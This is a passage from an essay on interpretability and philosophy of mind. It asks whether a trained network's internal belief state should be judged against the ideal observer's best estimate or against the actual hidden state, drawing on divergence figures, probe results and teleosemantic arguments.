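| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.085 | 1.20 |

If the target is the best estimate, the first network is exactly right and the second is in error. If the target is the actual state, both are in error, and the first is further off. (With the network's distribution first, as Kiefer and Hohwy prefer, both figures in the last column would be infinite, because the network gives some probability to states that the target rules out.)

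Over many occasions with the same evidence, the same network does better on average whichever target is used. The first network's average divergence from the actual state is about 0.80 nats and the second's is about 0.89, and the difference before rounding is the same 0.085. The choice of target does, however, affect whether a particular state is an error.

Scoring a network against the actual state can make perfect reasoning look poor. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, even an ideal observer would pick the actual state only 56 per cent of the time with the most informative symbols, 52 per cent with less informative ones and 38 per cent with the least informative. Probes on the trained networks came within about one percentage point of these limits, so nearly all the networks' "errors" about the actual state came from the limited evidence rather than from how the networks processed it.

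In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) scored a network against both targets in a more realistic setting. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while a hidden variable with eight possible values slightly altered its choice of words. Jerpelea trained a smaller network on this text. A probe on the smaller network recovered the ideal observer's probabilities with an R² of 0.49 and identified the actual value 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the ideal observer.

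But this observer had information that the smaller network lacked, including the writer's exact word probabilities under each value of the variable. A network could make perfect use of the text it was given and still fall short of that standard. The prompts used by Balcells and colleagues raise the same problem. After a hundred letters, the best estimate for someone who has yet to work out the process differs from the belief state of someone who already knows it. An experimenter who defines the target as "the best estimate" therefore also has to say what information it is based on.

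If training fixes the target, there is a good case that the target is the best estimate of the hidden state rather than the state itself. The loss function scores predictions of symbols, and predictions based on the best estimate have the lowest average loss. Training never compares the network with the hidden state. Shai and colleagues also point out that infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same sequences. For example, we could split state 1 into two states, 1a and 1b, that behave identically. The symbols would have the same statistics and training would have the same effect, but the actual state would be 1a or 1b instead of 1. It would be strange to say that the network is now wrong because it doesn't tell them apart.

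This argument is not decisive, because someone who favours the actual state can ignore distinctions that never affect the symbols, but the difference between states 1 and 2 does affect them. In everyday life we also usually judge beliefs by the facts. A traveller who believes from the timetable that a train leaves at noon has a false belief if it leaves at ten past, even if it was sensible to trust the timetable.

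The disagreement is partly about content. The network's state might represent that *these symbols make state 1 70 per cent likely*, which is true in the example. Or it might represent, with 70 per cent confidence, that *the process is in state 1*, which is false if the process is in state 2. The point has the same position in the triangle in both cases, so we cannot tell from the structure which content the network's state has.

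How the network uses its internal state may help determine the target. If the network only predicts symbols, the best estimate seems the better target. The same internal state might instead guide a robot that must open one of three doors, where only the door matching the hidden state has a charger behind it. The robot's success would then depend directly on the actual hidden state, so Millikan and Shea would both have reason to treat that as the target.
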